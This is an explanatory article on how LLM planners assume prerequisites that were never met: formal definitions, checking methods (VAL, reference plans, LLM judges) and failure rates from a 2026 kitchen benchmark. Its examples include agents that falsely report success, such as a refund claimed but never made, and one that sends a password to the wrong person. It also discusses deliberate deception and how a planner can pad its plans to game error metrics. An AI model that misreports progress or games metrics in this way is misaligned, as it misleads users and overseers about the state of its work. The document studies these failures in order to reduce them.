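# Hallucinated progress in LLM task planners: how plans come to assume unfinished prerequisites, how often, and what reduces it

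## What it means for a plan to assume progress that has not happened

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can choose a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. Its traditional tools are symbolic planners, which search through a formal model of the world that an expert has written by hand. A large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, offers a looser route: the user states the goal in ordinary words and the model writes out the steps. A model in this role, alone or inside an agent that also carries out the steps, is an LLM planner. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, write the job as a formula:

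p = (a₀, a₁, …, aₜ) = plan(E, g; Θ, P)

Here E is the environment, g the goal, Θ the model's parameters, P the prompt, and p the output, a list of actions. The formula does not represent what each action does to the world, so the list can include a step that nothing before it has made possible.

Hallucinated progress is a working label for two closely related errors, in which either a plan or an agent's report on its own work treats a state as reached when nobody has brought it about.

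### States, actions and a closed fridge

Suppose a household robot is asked to put the milk on the table. The milk is in a closed fridge, and the robot is at the table with an empty gripper. An LLM planner writes four steps: walk to the fridge, take the milk, walk to the table, put the milk on the table. A person following this plan would open the fridge without noticing that the step is missing, but a robot that does only what the plan lists would try to take the milk while the door is still closed. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of LLMs as planners for simulated household agents, reports that models sometimes made this mistake, leaving out the step of opening a closed object before fetching something from inside it.

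The state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, the changes it makes to the state. Taking the milk has four preconditions: the robot is at the fridge, the fridge is open, the milk is in it, and the gripper is empty. Its effects are that the robot holds the milk, the milk is no longer in the fridge, and the gripper is no longer empty. Researchers usually write such definitions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, or in something modelled on it. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of cooking plans, follows the same scheme. Its "grab" action requires empty hands and an object the agent can grab, and leaves the agent holding that object.

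A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end, and in the milk example those facts are enough. Some goals also restrict the order of events, such as requiring clean dishes before any cooking. Li and colleagues write their goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states that can express such requirements.

Planners also differ in when they choose their steps. An open-loop planner writes the whole plan before anyone acts, while a closed-loop planner chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Huang and colleagues draw a similar line between methods that split up the whole task first and methods that mix splitting with acting. Splitting first keeps the sub-tasks close to the original request, but one faulty step makes the plan fail unless some extra mechanism adjusts it. Mixing the two tolerates faults better, though over a long run the model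 may drift from the goal. *ProLoop* (2026), a robot planning framework, is strongly closed-loop. Its planner produces one subgoal at a time so that later decisions can rest on confirmed outcomes. In the kitchen, an open-loop plan already includes "take the milk" before the robot moves. A closed-loop planner can observe the closed door first and so has another chance to add the missing step, though it may still fail to do so.

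### The formal definition

Let the starting state s₀ be a set of true facts, with every unlisted fact false. Each action a has a set of preconditions pre(a), a set of facts that it makes true, add(a), and a set that it makes false, del(a). If the preconditions of aᵢ hold in sᵢ₋₁, carrying it out gives

sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ)

which is the old state minus the deleted facts plus the added ones. A plan a₁…aₙ is executable from s₀ if pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every i, that is, if each action's preconditions hold in the state that the actions before it have left. It is valid if, in addition, the goal holds at the end: g ⊆ sₙ. A skipped prerequisite is a fact in pre(aᵢ) that is false in sᵢ₋₁.

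For the robot, s₀ = {robot at table, milk in fridge, gripper empty}. Walking to the fridge replaces "robot at table" with "robot at fridge", which gives s₁. Taking the milk requires "fridge open", which s₁ does not contain, so the plan stops being executable at step two. Adding "open the fridge" between the two steps makes every check pass, including the check on the goal.

A plan can be executable without being valid. If the goal is to deliver milk, a plan that consists only of walking to the fridge is executable and skips no prerequisite, but it does not achieve the goal. The definition depends on the state just before each action, not on the history of the plan, so it also covers a planner that opens the fridge, shuts it and then tries to take the milk, even though an earlier step had met the prerequisite of an open fridge.

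Skipped prerequisites are harder to count than to define, because the equation gives no next state once a precondition has failed. If the robot fails to take the milk, putting it on the table also fails because the gripper is empty. But if the executor, the program that runs the plan on a model of the world, treats the milk as taken, the last step passes. One missing step can therefore produce one error or two, depending on the executor's convention. A plan can also satisfy every listed precondition and still spoil the result, as when a cook cuts salad on a board that held raw chicken. Lu and colleagues call this a latent failure, and it counts as a skipped prerequisite only if the model of the world makes a clean board a precondition.

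### From a false report to a faulty plan

A reader can find a skipped prerequisite in a written plan before anyone acts on it. A false progress report arises during execution, when the agent signals that a stage is complete but the state of the environment contradicts it. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) defines a report as reliable if the agent issues it where it has a duty to report and it names the stage that the environment's state implies at that moment. A report can be a function call rather than a sentence. In one of the paper's telecom support tasks, the agent called `done()` when the customer's connection measured 27.5 Mbps, although the task required at least 200, and the program running the agent stopped.

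A false report that the whole task is complete is called a false success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines the term as a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the programmatic state of the environment. For instance, an airline agent tells a customer that $686 has been refunded to her card, but the database has no record of the refund. In an honest failure, by contrast, the agent admits that it could not finish or hands the case to a human. A false report about a single stage is narrower and may occur in a task that later succeeds.

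Reports can also understate progress. Wang and colleagues found many that named a stage the task had already passed. These errors are not hallucinated progress, but a plain score of report accuracy counts both kinds of error together.

A false report can lead directly to a faulty plan. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop around a belief state bₜ, the agent's picture of an environment it cannot observe directly. The agent derives its next plan from that picture and the goal, pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g), turns the plan into an action, observes what follows and updates the picture. Suppose the robot pulls at the fridge door and the door sticks, but the robot records "fridge open". Its next plan then begins with taking the milk. That plan is correct given bₜ, but it skips a prerequisite in the true state sₜ, where the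 door is still closed. Even a planner that never omits a step its beliefs call for will make this error whenever it replans from a false record.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious case, in which an agent had to send new passwords to several employees through a chat program. After messaging Mike Chen, it tried to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, but its click command was malformed and Mike's chat stayed open. The agent assumed the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. The false belief directly affected the agent's next action, without any report to a user.

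The closed fridge blocks the robot's hand, and that failure can prompt a new plan. The chat program delivered the message, so there was no blocked action to prompt one. Lu and colleagues point out that the common routine of planning, executing and replanning assumes that failures show up as blocked actions, which is not true in the chat case.

### Neighbouring errors

Some other errors by LLM planners look much the same in a log as assumed progress. The most familiar is naming an object that does not exist. *HEAL* (2025), a study of LLM-driven agents in simulated scenes, groups this with errors of state by defining hallucination to include any object or state in the model's output that the scene does not support. *EmbodiedEval* (2025), a benchmark of agents that work from images, classifies imagined objects separately from poor estimation of the state. The separation is useful because the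 two errors need different repairs. If there is milk behind a closed door, adding a step to open the door fixes the plan, but if the house has no milk and the robot has no way to get any, the plan needs a different goal.

The formal definition needs a restriction to exclude impossible uses of an object. Lu and colleagues give each object a location, fixed properties such as being cuttable, and changeable states such as being raw or cooked. A precondition can refer to any of these. A plan to chop a liquid therefore violates a precondition, as the milk plan does, but no earlier step could have made the liquid choppable, so the error does not involve progress. A skipped prerequisite should therefore concern a changeable fact. When classifying causes, Lu and colleagues similarly separate "affordance violations", such as chopping a liquid, from "state tracking errors", such as pouring from an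 empty container.

One of their state tracking errors is opening a fridge that is already open. If the action requires a closed door, the plan formally fails a precondition, but the planner has overlooked progress that did happen. Li and colleagues have a separate category, the additional step, for actions toward something already achieved. A count of hallucinated progress should exclude these cases.

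Misreading the goal is a separate fault. In tests by Li and colleagues, some models listed an open freezer among the final goals for the task "drinking water". A plan for a misread goal can still be fully executable, because the definition of a skipped prerequisite does not involve the goal g. False success does depend on g, so an agent that misunderstands the request, achieves what it understood and announces completion has made a false report, caused by its misreading at the start of the task.

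Deliberate deception is the hardest case to distinguish, because a false report is defined only by the claim and the actual state of the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of simulated agents that must decide when to report completion, found false reports of success from agents that had made no progress. The model may have misjudged the state or used the report as a default way to end the episode, and behaviour alone could not show which. An agent that registered the task as unfinished and claimed success in order to mislead would leave the same record. Calling a report deceptive therefore requires evidence of what the model represented at the time.

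### Hard cases

Whether a plan skips a prerequisite depends on which actions its recipient can perform. Few people would call the plan "get the milk from the fridge and put it on the table" defective for a person, although no step opens the door, because "get from the fridge" includes opening it. For a robot with separate commands for opening and grasping, the plan is missing a step. Li and colleagues built both readings into their tests. When a model writes a list of subgoals, a search program fills in concrete actions between them and the best resulting sequence determines the score, so a list that jumps from "next to the fridge" to "holding the milk" can pass. When a model writes an action sequence, the same gap is an error. They also note how much ordinary speech omits. For example, "put the turkey on the table" means that the turkey goes on a plate and the plate on the table.

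A plan can also pass or fail this definition by luck. Somebody may have left the fridge open before the robot arrived, in which case the four-step plan is executable and skips nothing by the definition, even if the planner never took the door into account. The same plan fails in a house where the fridge is closed. Because the definition is applied to one starting state, only a trial from several starting states would show that the planner ignores the door. Conversely, if someone has finished the milk and the planner had no means of knowing, the plan contains a false precondition, but this should hardly count against the planner. A fair count separates these errors from errors about facts that the planner had.

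An agent that announces success without checking can also be right by luck, in which case its report is not false. Advani discusses a related idea from Cao and colleagues, "corrupt success", in which an agent earns full marks despite breaking the required procedure, sometimes because a wrong procedure happened to produce the right end state. Corrupt success cannot overlap with false success, which by definition requires that the task failed.

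Finally, the user may have authorized the assumption. If the owner says "the fridge is open, just bring the milk", then "fridge open" belongs in s₀ and the four-step plan is sound. If the owner is wrong, the robot will fail, but the planner did not skip a step it had reason to include. The authorization has to come from the user, however. Zhang and colleagues classify actions that rely on intentions the user never stated as unfaithful to the task instructions. A planner that writes "assuming the fridge is open" without the user having said so is an intermediate case, because the prerequisite is still missing but the user can see the gap and object. A checker should add every authorized fact to the starting state beforehand and count openly declared assumptions separately.

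### Published names

The error has no settled name, and the existing names cover different things. *From Language to Action* (2026), which tests LLM agents as robot controllers, compares a model's own assessment of its success with the simulator's record and describes models that "hallucinate success". *Verify then Steer* (Hou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses "progress hallucination" for navigation agents whose attention shifts to later instructions too early for their position.

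| Published name | Source | Nearest form | Difference in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition violation | Lu and colleagues | Skipped prerequisite | Includes impossible uses and invented objects |
| Missing step | Li and colleagues | Skipped prerequisite | Leaves out wrong order, a separate category |
| Sub-intention omission or disorder | Lin and colleagues | Skipped prerequisite | Concerns parts of a task, which need not be preconditions |
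| Assuming unreached states | Zhang and colleagues | Acting on a false record | Requires no report |
| Execution hallucination | Lin and colleagues | False progress report | Its sub-types concern only the use of tools |
| False success | Advani | False progress report | Whole task only |
| Hallucinated success | *From Language to Action* | False progress report | Whole task only |
| Progress hallucination | Hou and colleagues | False belief about progress | Read from the model's attention |

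Researchers disagree about what counts as a "hallucination". Zhang and colleagues use the word only for actions based on fabricated or misperceived context, so they class an agent's attempt to walk without first standing up as a planning error. Lin and colleagues define reasoning hallucinations as plausible-looking plans that are logically flawed or unsupported, which would include this error. The disagreement is about the cause of the error, and it does not have to be settled before comparing a plan with the state.

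The survey by Lin and colleagues sorts agent hallucinations into five types by where they arise in the agent's loop: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication. Skipped prerequisites belong under reasoning. When an agent divides a task into parts that depend on one another, it may leave out a necessary part (omission) or put the parts in the wrong order (disorder). A plan with no step for opening the fridge is a case of omission, and a plan that opens it after taking the milk is a case of disorder. Both plans fail the same formal test because the fridge is still closed when the agent tries to take the milk. In the survey's own example of a faulty division, an agent plans a picnic for ten people on a budget of 500 yuan but leaves out the calculation of costs. The agent can still buy the food without that calculation, so it is a safeguard rather than a strict precondition.

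False progress reports fit the survey's definition of execution hallucinations almost exactly: agents claim to have completed sub-stages that they have not performed or accomplished. But the survey lists only two sub-types, choosing a wrong or non-existent tool and calling a tool with wrong parameters. A robot that pulls correctly at a stuck fridge door and reports it open has done neither. Its error might count as a perception hallucination if the camera misread the door, or as a memorization hallucination if the robot stored "fridge open" and later relied on that entry without checking it. The plan to take the milk that follows looks like a reasoning error.

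## How to check a written plan for missing prerequisites

The definition of an executable plan can be turned almost directly into a checking program. Someone first has to write a model of the world (the possible actions, with their preconditions and effects) and state the starting situation and the goal. Checking then takes little computation, because the program reads the plan once and does not search for a better one. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) relies on this when it runs a plan validator inside a procedure that samples many candidate plans.

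### The procedure

1. Parse the written step into an action name and its arguments.
2. Bind each argument to an object, place or amount in the model of the world.
3. Test every precondition of the bound action against the current state.
4. Record the step number and each unmet fact if any test fails.
5. Apply the action's effects to get the next state. If a test failed, follow a policy fixed in advance.
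6. After the last step, test the goal against the final state.

Many automatic checks first go wrong at parsing, because an LLM planner writes text and the checker needs symbols. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of LLMs on classical planning problems, prompts the model to write one action per line. Its program then matches each line to a template, or takes the verb as the action and the nouns as its objects. If the program cannot extract a plan, it marks the answer wrong. That is reasonable for an overall score, but a count of skipped prerequisites needs a separate category for unreadable plans, which don't show whether the model skipped any. *Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) tested open models on small business workflows and found that two coding models, CodeLlama-34B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B, consistently failed to write plans in the expected format.

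Binding can create errors that the planner did not make. If a plan uses the word "stone" and the world model contains only "cobblestone", a strict checker reports an unknown object, even though any player of the game would understand the step.

The goal test catches plans that are executable but not valid. In Kang's tests on solvable problems, Llama-3.1-405B, given the shorter of two prompts, wrote executable plans 91% of the time and valid ones 85% of the time.

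### A worked example: the iron pickaxe

In the video game Minecraft, players gather raw materials and craft them into tools. Suppose the goal is an iron pickaxe and the inventory is empty. An LLM planner writes ten steps: chop 3 logs, make 12 planks, make 4 sticks, make a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe, mine 3 cobblestone, make a stone pickaxe, mine 3 iron ore, smelt 3 ingots, make an iron pickaxe.

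The example's recipes come from published sources. In *SoMi-ToM* (2025), a benchmark of social reasoning set in Minecraft, 1 log makes 4 planks, 2 planks make 4 sticks, and 4 planks make a crafting table. Every basic pickaxe takes 2 sticks and 3 units of its material, according to the Minecraft Wiki, and a furnace takes 8 cobblestone, according to PC Gamer's *How to use a Minecraft Blast Furnace*. Making a pickaxe or furnace requires a crafting table, mining cobblestone requires any pickaxe, and mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe or better. The example ignores tool wear, which is harmless here because a wooden pickaxe lasts for 60 uses. It also ignores fuel, and that omission matters more, as the discussion of VAL below explains.

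The inventory records amounts, so some facts are now comparisons such as "sticks ≥ 2", and effects add to or subtract from those amounts. The rest of the procedure is the same.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Met? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chop 3 logs | None | Yes | 3 logs |
| 2 | Make 12 planks | 3 logs | Yes | 12 planks |
| 3 | Make 4 sticks | 2 planks | Yes | 10 planks, 4 sticks |
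| 4 | Make crafting table | 4 planks | Yes | 6 planks, 4 sticks, table |
| 5 | Make wooden pickaxe | Table, 3 planks, 2 sticks | Yes | 3 planks, 2 sticks, table, wooden pickaxe |
| 6 | Mine 3 cobblestone | Any pickaxe | Yes | As before, plus 3 cobblestone |
| 7 | Make stone pickaxe | Table, 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | Yes | 3 planks, table, wooden and stone pickaxes |
| 8 | Mine 3 iron ore | Stone pickaxe | Yes | As before, plus 3 iron ore |
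| 9 | Smelt 3 ingots | Furnace, 3 iron ore | No furnace | Depends on the policy |
| 10 | Make iron pickaxe | Table, 3 ingots, 2 sticks | No sticks | Depends on the policy |

The furnace is missing because no step made one, whereas steps 5 and 7 used up the sticks that the plan had made. A checker that looks only for an earlier step that made sticks would pass step 10, so the checker must also subtract the items each step uses.

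A similar shortage appears in a trace from *BAR* (2025), a paper on a Minecraft agent that reasons backward from its goal. The agent starts with 2 logs and turns them into 8 planks. Making sticks and a crafting table leaves 2 planks, but a wooden pickaxe needs 3, so crafting it fails. The environment reports the inventory and the failure, and the agent goes to get another log. An open-loop plan gets no such feedback before execution unless a checker provides it.

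### What happens after a violation

At step 9, the checker must choose which state to carry forward. The four possible policies produce different scores for the same ten-step plan. The last column of the table below adds a rule from *SoMi-ToM*'s recipe that the player must place the crafting table before using it. The plan has no step for placing the table.

| Policy | Count under the simple rules | Goal test | Count if the table must be placed |
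|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first violation | 1 violation | Not reached | 1 violation |
| Skip the failed step and go on | 2 violations | Fails | 6 violations |
| Apply the failed step's effects anyway | 2 violations | Passes | 4 violations |
| Insert the missing actions | 3 insertions | Passes | 4 insertions |

If the check stops at the first violation, it finds only the furnace. *GAVEL* (2026), a planning framework that simulates an LLM's plan on a graph of the world, also stops its simulation at the first violation. This reliably locates the first violation but gives only a lower bound on the total number.

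If the checker skips step 9 instead, no ingots exist, so step 10 lacks both ingots and sticks. Two steps then fail with three unmet facts between them, so researchers have to state whether they count steps or facts. The ingots are missing only because the furnace is. The stricter rule causes more of these knock-on failures. Without a placed table there is no wooden pickaxe, so there is no cobblestone, and every step from 5 to 10 fails.

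Applying the effects anyway avoids the cascade but produces an impossible state. The ingots appear without a furnace, and step 10 fails only for lack of sticks. The stick count drops to −2 unless the program holds it at zero, and the inventory still gains an iron pickaxe, so the goal test passes even though nobody could carry out the plan. Under this policy, a passed goal test is meaningful only if the violation count is zero. Lu and colleagues' kitchen executor combines two policies. It skips a step that names an unknown action or object, but applies the effects of a step whose preconditions fail and counts each unmet precondition separately.

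Inserting the missing actions shows how much the plan lacks. The checker adds "mine 8 cobblestone" and "make a furnace" before step 9, and "make 4 sticks" before step 10. The 3 remaining planks are enough for the sticks. Some missing actions follow directly from the failed precondition. For example, *GAVEL* has a repair routine that adds a movement step when a robot is too far from an object to grasp it. Other gaps need a search, and the number of insertions then depends on how finely the model divides actions. If mining takes one action per block, the three insertions become ten. The number also depends on which edits the checker allows, since raising step 6 from 3 to 11 cobblestone removes one insertion.

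The four policies differ only in what they do after the first violation, so they all give the same result for whether a plan contains any. Studies that use different policies can therefore be compared on the share of plans without a violation, provided that their models of the world match, but not on the number of violations per plan.

### Units, and the chance of a clean plan

Published error rates use at least four units: violations per step, violations per plan, the share of plans with any violation, and violations per failed plan. They can make one planner look very different. Suppose a planner violates a precondition at 2% of its steps and writes plans of 25 steps. It averages 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 violations per plan, whether or not its errors are independent. To get the share of clean plans, let hᵢ be the chance that step i contains a violation when all the steps before it were clean. Then

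P(clean plan) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

This is exact. If the errors are independent and every step has the same error probability p, each factor becomes 1 − p and

P(clean plan) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of p = 2% per step and n = 25 steps, about 60% of plans are clean. The other 40% fail, with an average of 0.5/0.4, or about 1.3, violations each. At 50 steps, the same error rate leaves only 36% of plans clean. For 90% of 25-step plans to be clean, the error rate would have to be about 0.4% per step.

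Independence often fails, and the formula can then underestimate or overestimate the share of clean plans. It underestimates when tasks differ in difficulty. If half of the tasks cause no errors and the other half cause errors at 4% of steps, the average is still 2%, but 68% of plans are clean. Cascades also lead to underestimates because they add violations to plans that had already failed. Systematic omissions lead to overestimates. If every plan in a set has 25 steps and leaves out the furnace exactly once, the error rate is 4% per step and the formula predicts that 36% of plans are clean, but none are.

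Precondition failures clustered in some plans in the kitchen tests by Lu and colleagues from March 2026. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.75 failures per plan over 100 cooking tasks of roughly 25 steps. If the failures had occurred independently, about 16% of the plans would have had none, but 26% had none. Some of the clustering may come from single steps with several unmet preconditions, because their executor counts each one separately.

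A checker that stops at the first violation estimates the hᵢ directly, but only if the denominator excludes the steps it never reached. For the iron-pickaxe plan, the correct figure is one violation in nine steps, not one in ten. A planner can also lower its per-step rate by padding its plans with harmless actions. In Kang's tests, no optimal plan needed more than 8 steps. The models' plans ran to as many as 32, though fewer than 1% went past 10. An empty plan has no violations, which is another reason to report the goal test next to the violation count.

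### Symbolic executors and VAL

The standard program for this job is VAL, a validator for plans written in PDDL. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe how they first built it for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. It takes a domain file with the actions, a problem file with the starting state and goal, and the plan. In PDDL the smelting step from the example could read:

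```
(:action smelt-ingots
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (have-furnace) (>= (ore) 3))
  :effect (and (decrease (ore) 3) (increase (ingots) 3)))
```

VAL tests the goal only if every action in the plan can be executed, according to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025). By default, it reports only that a plan has failed. A verbose setting names the failed actions, and a further setting gives advice listing the conditions that would have to change. If an action needs a wooden or a stone pickaxe and the player has neither, the advice is that at least one must be present, and a count of violations should treat this as one, not two. The advice does not name the action that would make the missing condition true.

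Programs built around VAL record this information in an easily counted form. *SCOPE* (2026), a system that revises its own symbolic model while planning, extracts the index of the failing action, the missing facts and the unmet goals. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) divides VAL's feedback into unmet preconditions, unmet goals and invalid arguments. Only the unmet preconditions can include skipped prerequisites, and a human or another rule still has to remove impossible actions, such as chopping a liquid, from that group.

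If a symbolic checker's model of the world lacks a precondition, the checker passes plans that fail in reality. For example, the repaired thirteen-step Minecraft plan passes without setting aside the fuel that smelting burns, because the simplified rules don't include fuel. Such gaps are easy to leave because people who write specifications tend to omit what everyone takes for granted, as *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* points out about plans for emergency response teams. Lu and colleagues add an audit after the last step to find latent failures, such as contaminated food and appliances left on, but it too catches only the hazards they wrote into it.

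A checker raises false alarms when its model lists prerequisites that an action doesn't need, or leaves out an action or effect. For example, a player in the real game can find an iron pickaxe in a chest in an abandoned mineshaft. A plan to search mineshaft chests may be unlikely to succeed, but it doesn't require a furnace. A checker whose model has no chests will reject the plan because it includes an unknown action.

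An easy way to test the model is to run it on plans that are known to work, then delete a step from each plan and run it again. If the model rejects a working plan, it probably has a precondition that is too strict or is missing an effect. If a plan still passes with a step deleted, either the step was unnecessary or the model is missing the precondition that the step satisfied. For example, deleting the step in *SoMi-ToM*'s recipe that places the crafting table would expose the gap in the simple rules above.

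The validator can also contain errors. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), who built a validator with a formal proof of correctness, warn that VAL's speed optimizations obscure how its code relates to the meaning of PDDL, so the two might not match. A more common problem is that the validator doesn't support the PDDL features a plan needs, which is why Kang could not use VAL for his workflows. Instead, he gave a symbolic planner the goal and required it to include the LLM's actions, then treated the LLM's plan as invalid if the planner's best solution was longer. For the iron-pickaxe plan, a planner that had to keep all ten actions would return thirteen, and the three added actions match the insertion count.

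### Comparison with a reference plan

An evaluator can compare the LLM's plan with a reference plan, which is a known solution written by a person or a symbolic planner. This comparison requires no preconditions or effects and can work well when a task has only one sensible solution, but most tasks have several. In an example from Valmeekam and colleagues, the reference plan solves a block-stacking problem in four actions. GPT-4 used six because it also moved a red block to the table unnecessarily. The validator accepted GPT-4's plan, but an exact comparison would have rejected it.

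Giving partial credit for similarity to a reference plan does not fix this and can rank a broken plan above a working one. For example, one eleven-step reference plan for the iron pickaxe makes 8 sticks at step 3, mines 11 cobblestone at step 6 and builds the furnace right after the stone pickaxe. If the comparison ignores amounts, the faulty ten-step plan differs from this reference by one missing action, while the repaired thirteen-step plan, which works, differs by four edits, so the faulty plan scores higher. A missing prerequisite is often one short line in a long text, and similarity scores give little weight to such small differences.

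*ProtoReasoning* (2025), which trains models on planning problems, avoids the difficulty by accepting any plan that passes VAL. It uses a reference only for questions that need one, such as whether a plan has the lowest possible cost. References can also be wrong. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports several faulty reference answers in Natural Plan, a Google benchmark of everyday planning tasks. Someone found them by checking the labels by hand after models did unexpectedly badly on trip planning. When references are necessary, collecting several per task and running each through an executor can reduce these problems.

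### A language-model judge with an error list

For the many goals that have no formal model, evaluators often ask a second LLM to read the plan and mark errors from a list. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) uses six error categories and gives the judge reference trajectories. It puts missing prerequisites under "Logic Error", along with bad ordering and circular reasoning, so the total for that category is not a count of skipped prerequisites. A list meant to measure hallucinated progress needs a separate category for missing prerequisites. The judge should also have to name the faulty step, the missing fact and the last step at which that fact was true, so that a person or a script can verify the claim.

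The main objection to using a model as a judge is that a model that cannot solve a task may be unable to recognize a wrong solution to it. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* raises this objection but still uses GPT-5-mini to judge plans by GPT-5.4, running it three times on the same results to estimate the uncertainty. Repeated runs reveal random variation in the judge's verdicts, but not errors it makes every time. For example, a judge that never subtracts used-up sticks will pass step 10 in all three runs.

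Judges also raise false alarms. A judge may apply the real game's rules and flag missing fuel in an environment that has no fuel, or it may treat the reference as the only correct route. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, lists 14 kinds of defect, including evaluators that penalize valid, equivalent alternatives.

These errors distort the measured rate most when the true rate is low. Suppose a judge catches 80% of faulty plans and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 40% of the plans are faulty, it flags 0.8 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 38%, which is close to the true share only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If 5% are faulty, it flags 13.5%, nearly three times the true share. An evaluator can estimate both error rates on tasks that also have an executor and solve the same equation for the true share. The correction is accurate on open-ended tasks only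 to the extent that the judge's error rates are the same there.

### Human review

People notice missing preconditions that no one wrote into a model, and they can tell an odd but workable plan from a broken one. They are much worse at keeping track of states and quantities. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine with a complicated starting condition, which fails only because nobody switched it on. Even a fault this simple is hard to spot among the other actions in a long plan. Similarly, the iron-pickaxe plan includes the line "make 4 sticks", but the reader finds the shortage only after doing two subtractions.

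Readers also supply missing steps without noticing, as with the closed fridge, so a reviewer should have a list of the actions the robot or program can perform and write down the state after each step. It helps to separate what went wrong from why. Two annotators sorted the latent failures found by Lu and colleagues' executor into three causes and reached a kappa of 0.716 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). They disagreed mostly where two causes had both contributed.

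Reviewers are slow, so they are best used where the other checks are weakest. If an executor exists, they should read a random sample of the plans it passed, because a precondition missing from the executor's rules can come to light only in those plans. For example, a reviewer may object that a passed plan doesn't account for fuel. The objection is a false alarm under the executor's simplified rules, but it identifies a precondition that those rules omit.

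## How often written plans skip prerequisites

Each of the large studies of 2026 counts skipped prerequisites as part of a wider class of error, so readers have to work out what share of that class they make up. The kitchen benchmark by Lu and colleagues comes closest to a separate count, because its executor tests every precondition mechanically. The other studies use a language model as the judge, which lets them cover many more kinds of task but makes their categories less exact.

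### Cooking plans in a symbolic kitchen

Lu and colleagues took 100 recipes from the how-to sites wikiHow and Instructables. The recipes have 2 to 18 written steps and involve an average of 26.6 of the kitchen's basic actions. In March 2026, six models each wrote a complete plan for every recipe without feedback from the kitchen.

The prompt gave the models the preconditions and effects of the available actions, and the starting place and condition of the objects. It also stated rules that cooks take for granted: the agent can hold only one object at a time, has to be where an object is before using it, and has to open a cabinet or fridge before taking anything out. A model that skipped one of these prerequisites therefore failed to apply a rule stated in the prompt.

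| Model | Plans with an immediate failure | Plans with a latent failure | Clean plans | Immediate failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 56% | 13% | 1.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 32% | 17% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 29% | 11% | 2.64 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 46% | 1% | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96% | 48% | 1% | 4.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 52% | 0% | 5.44 |

An immediate failure is a failed precondition or a step that names an unknown action or object. A clean plan has neither immediate nor latent failures. The paper's discussion of results reports latent failures in 29–52% of plans, but its abstract and results table give a maximum of 56%, the figure for GPT-5.4.

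Plans without an immediate failure often had a latent one. This was true of 13 of 26 such plans from GPT-5.4, 17 of 34 from Gemini 3 Flash, and 4 of 15 from Claude Opus 4.6. An executor that tested only preconditions would therefore have accepted twice as many plans from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash as were free of both kinds of failure.

Even a "clean" result isn't necessarily a success, because the executor's final audit in the published pseudocode doesn't check whether the dish served is the one requested. The audit would pass a cake made without baking powder, which Lu and colleagues give as an example of a latent failure.

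The ranking at the top of the table depends on whether we count faulty plans or individual failures. Gemini 3 Flash had immediate failures in fewer plans than GPT-5.4 but averaged more of them per plan, because its faulty plans contained about 3.0 each, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5.4. When choosing between the models, the share of faulty plans matters most if the user discards those plans, while the number of failures matters most if someone repairs them.

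Failures also cluster in some plans for models other than GPT-5.4. Assuming independent errors over 25 steps, the clean-plan formula predicts that 13% of Gemini 3 Flash's plans would be free of immediate failures, but 34% were. For Claude Opus 4.6, the formula predicts 6%, and the actual figure was 15%. The three open-weight models also did slightly better than predicted, but each had at most four such plans, too few for much of a comparison. The assumed plan length has little effect on the predictions. One of GPT-5.4's plans printed in the paper runs past step 50, but doubling the assumed length to 50 steps only raises the prediction for GPT-5.4 from 16% to 17%.

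With 100 recipes, a share of 74% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, and the difference between 13 and 17 clean plans is too small to rank GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The gap between model types is much larger: proprietary models averaged 2.12 immediate failures per plan, and open-weight models averaged 4.91. Some of this gap may come from the settings, since GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort, and Llama and Qwen ran with their thinking mode off. The rates describe fast, low-compute planning by these models, and possibly not the best they could do.

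### How many of these failures are skipped prerequisites

Lu and colleagues sort immediate failures into four causes. The most common in all six models is failure to track the state of the agent's own body. For example, a plan has the agent grab an egg while it is holding a bowl, or slice a lemon without first picking up the knife. These errors meet the formal definition of skipped prerequisites because an earlier step could have emptied the agent's hands or had it pick up the knife.

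Some errors in tracking objects and containers fit the definition, such as fetching an object from a place it has already left, but others do not, such as opening a fridge that is already open. The other two causes, impossible uses and invented objects, fall outside the definition. Lu and colleagues describe the invented objects as a small but notable portion. Skipped prerequisites therefore probably make up most of the immediate failures, and the 66–99% is an upper limit on the share of plans that break a listed prerequisite.

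That ceiling is partly due to the kitchen's rule that the agent can hold only one object at a time. If the agent could hold two, as a person or a robot with two grippers can, some of the same plans would pass unchanged. The rule is realistic for many robots, but the rate is likely to differ for planners that control a different body or none at all.

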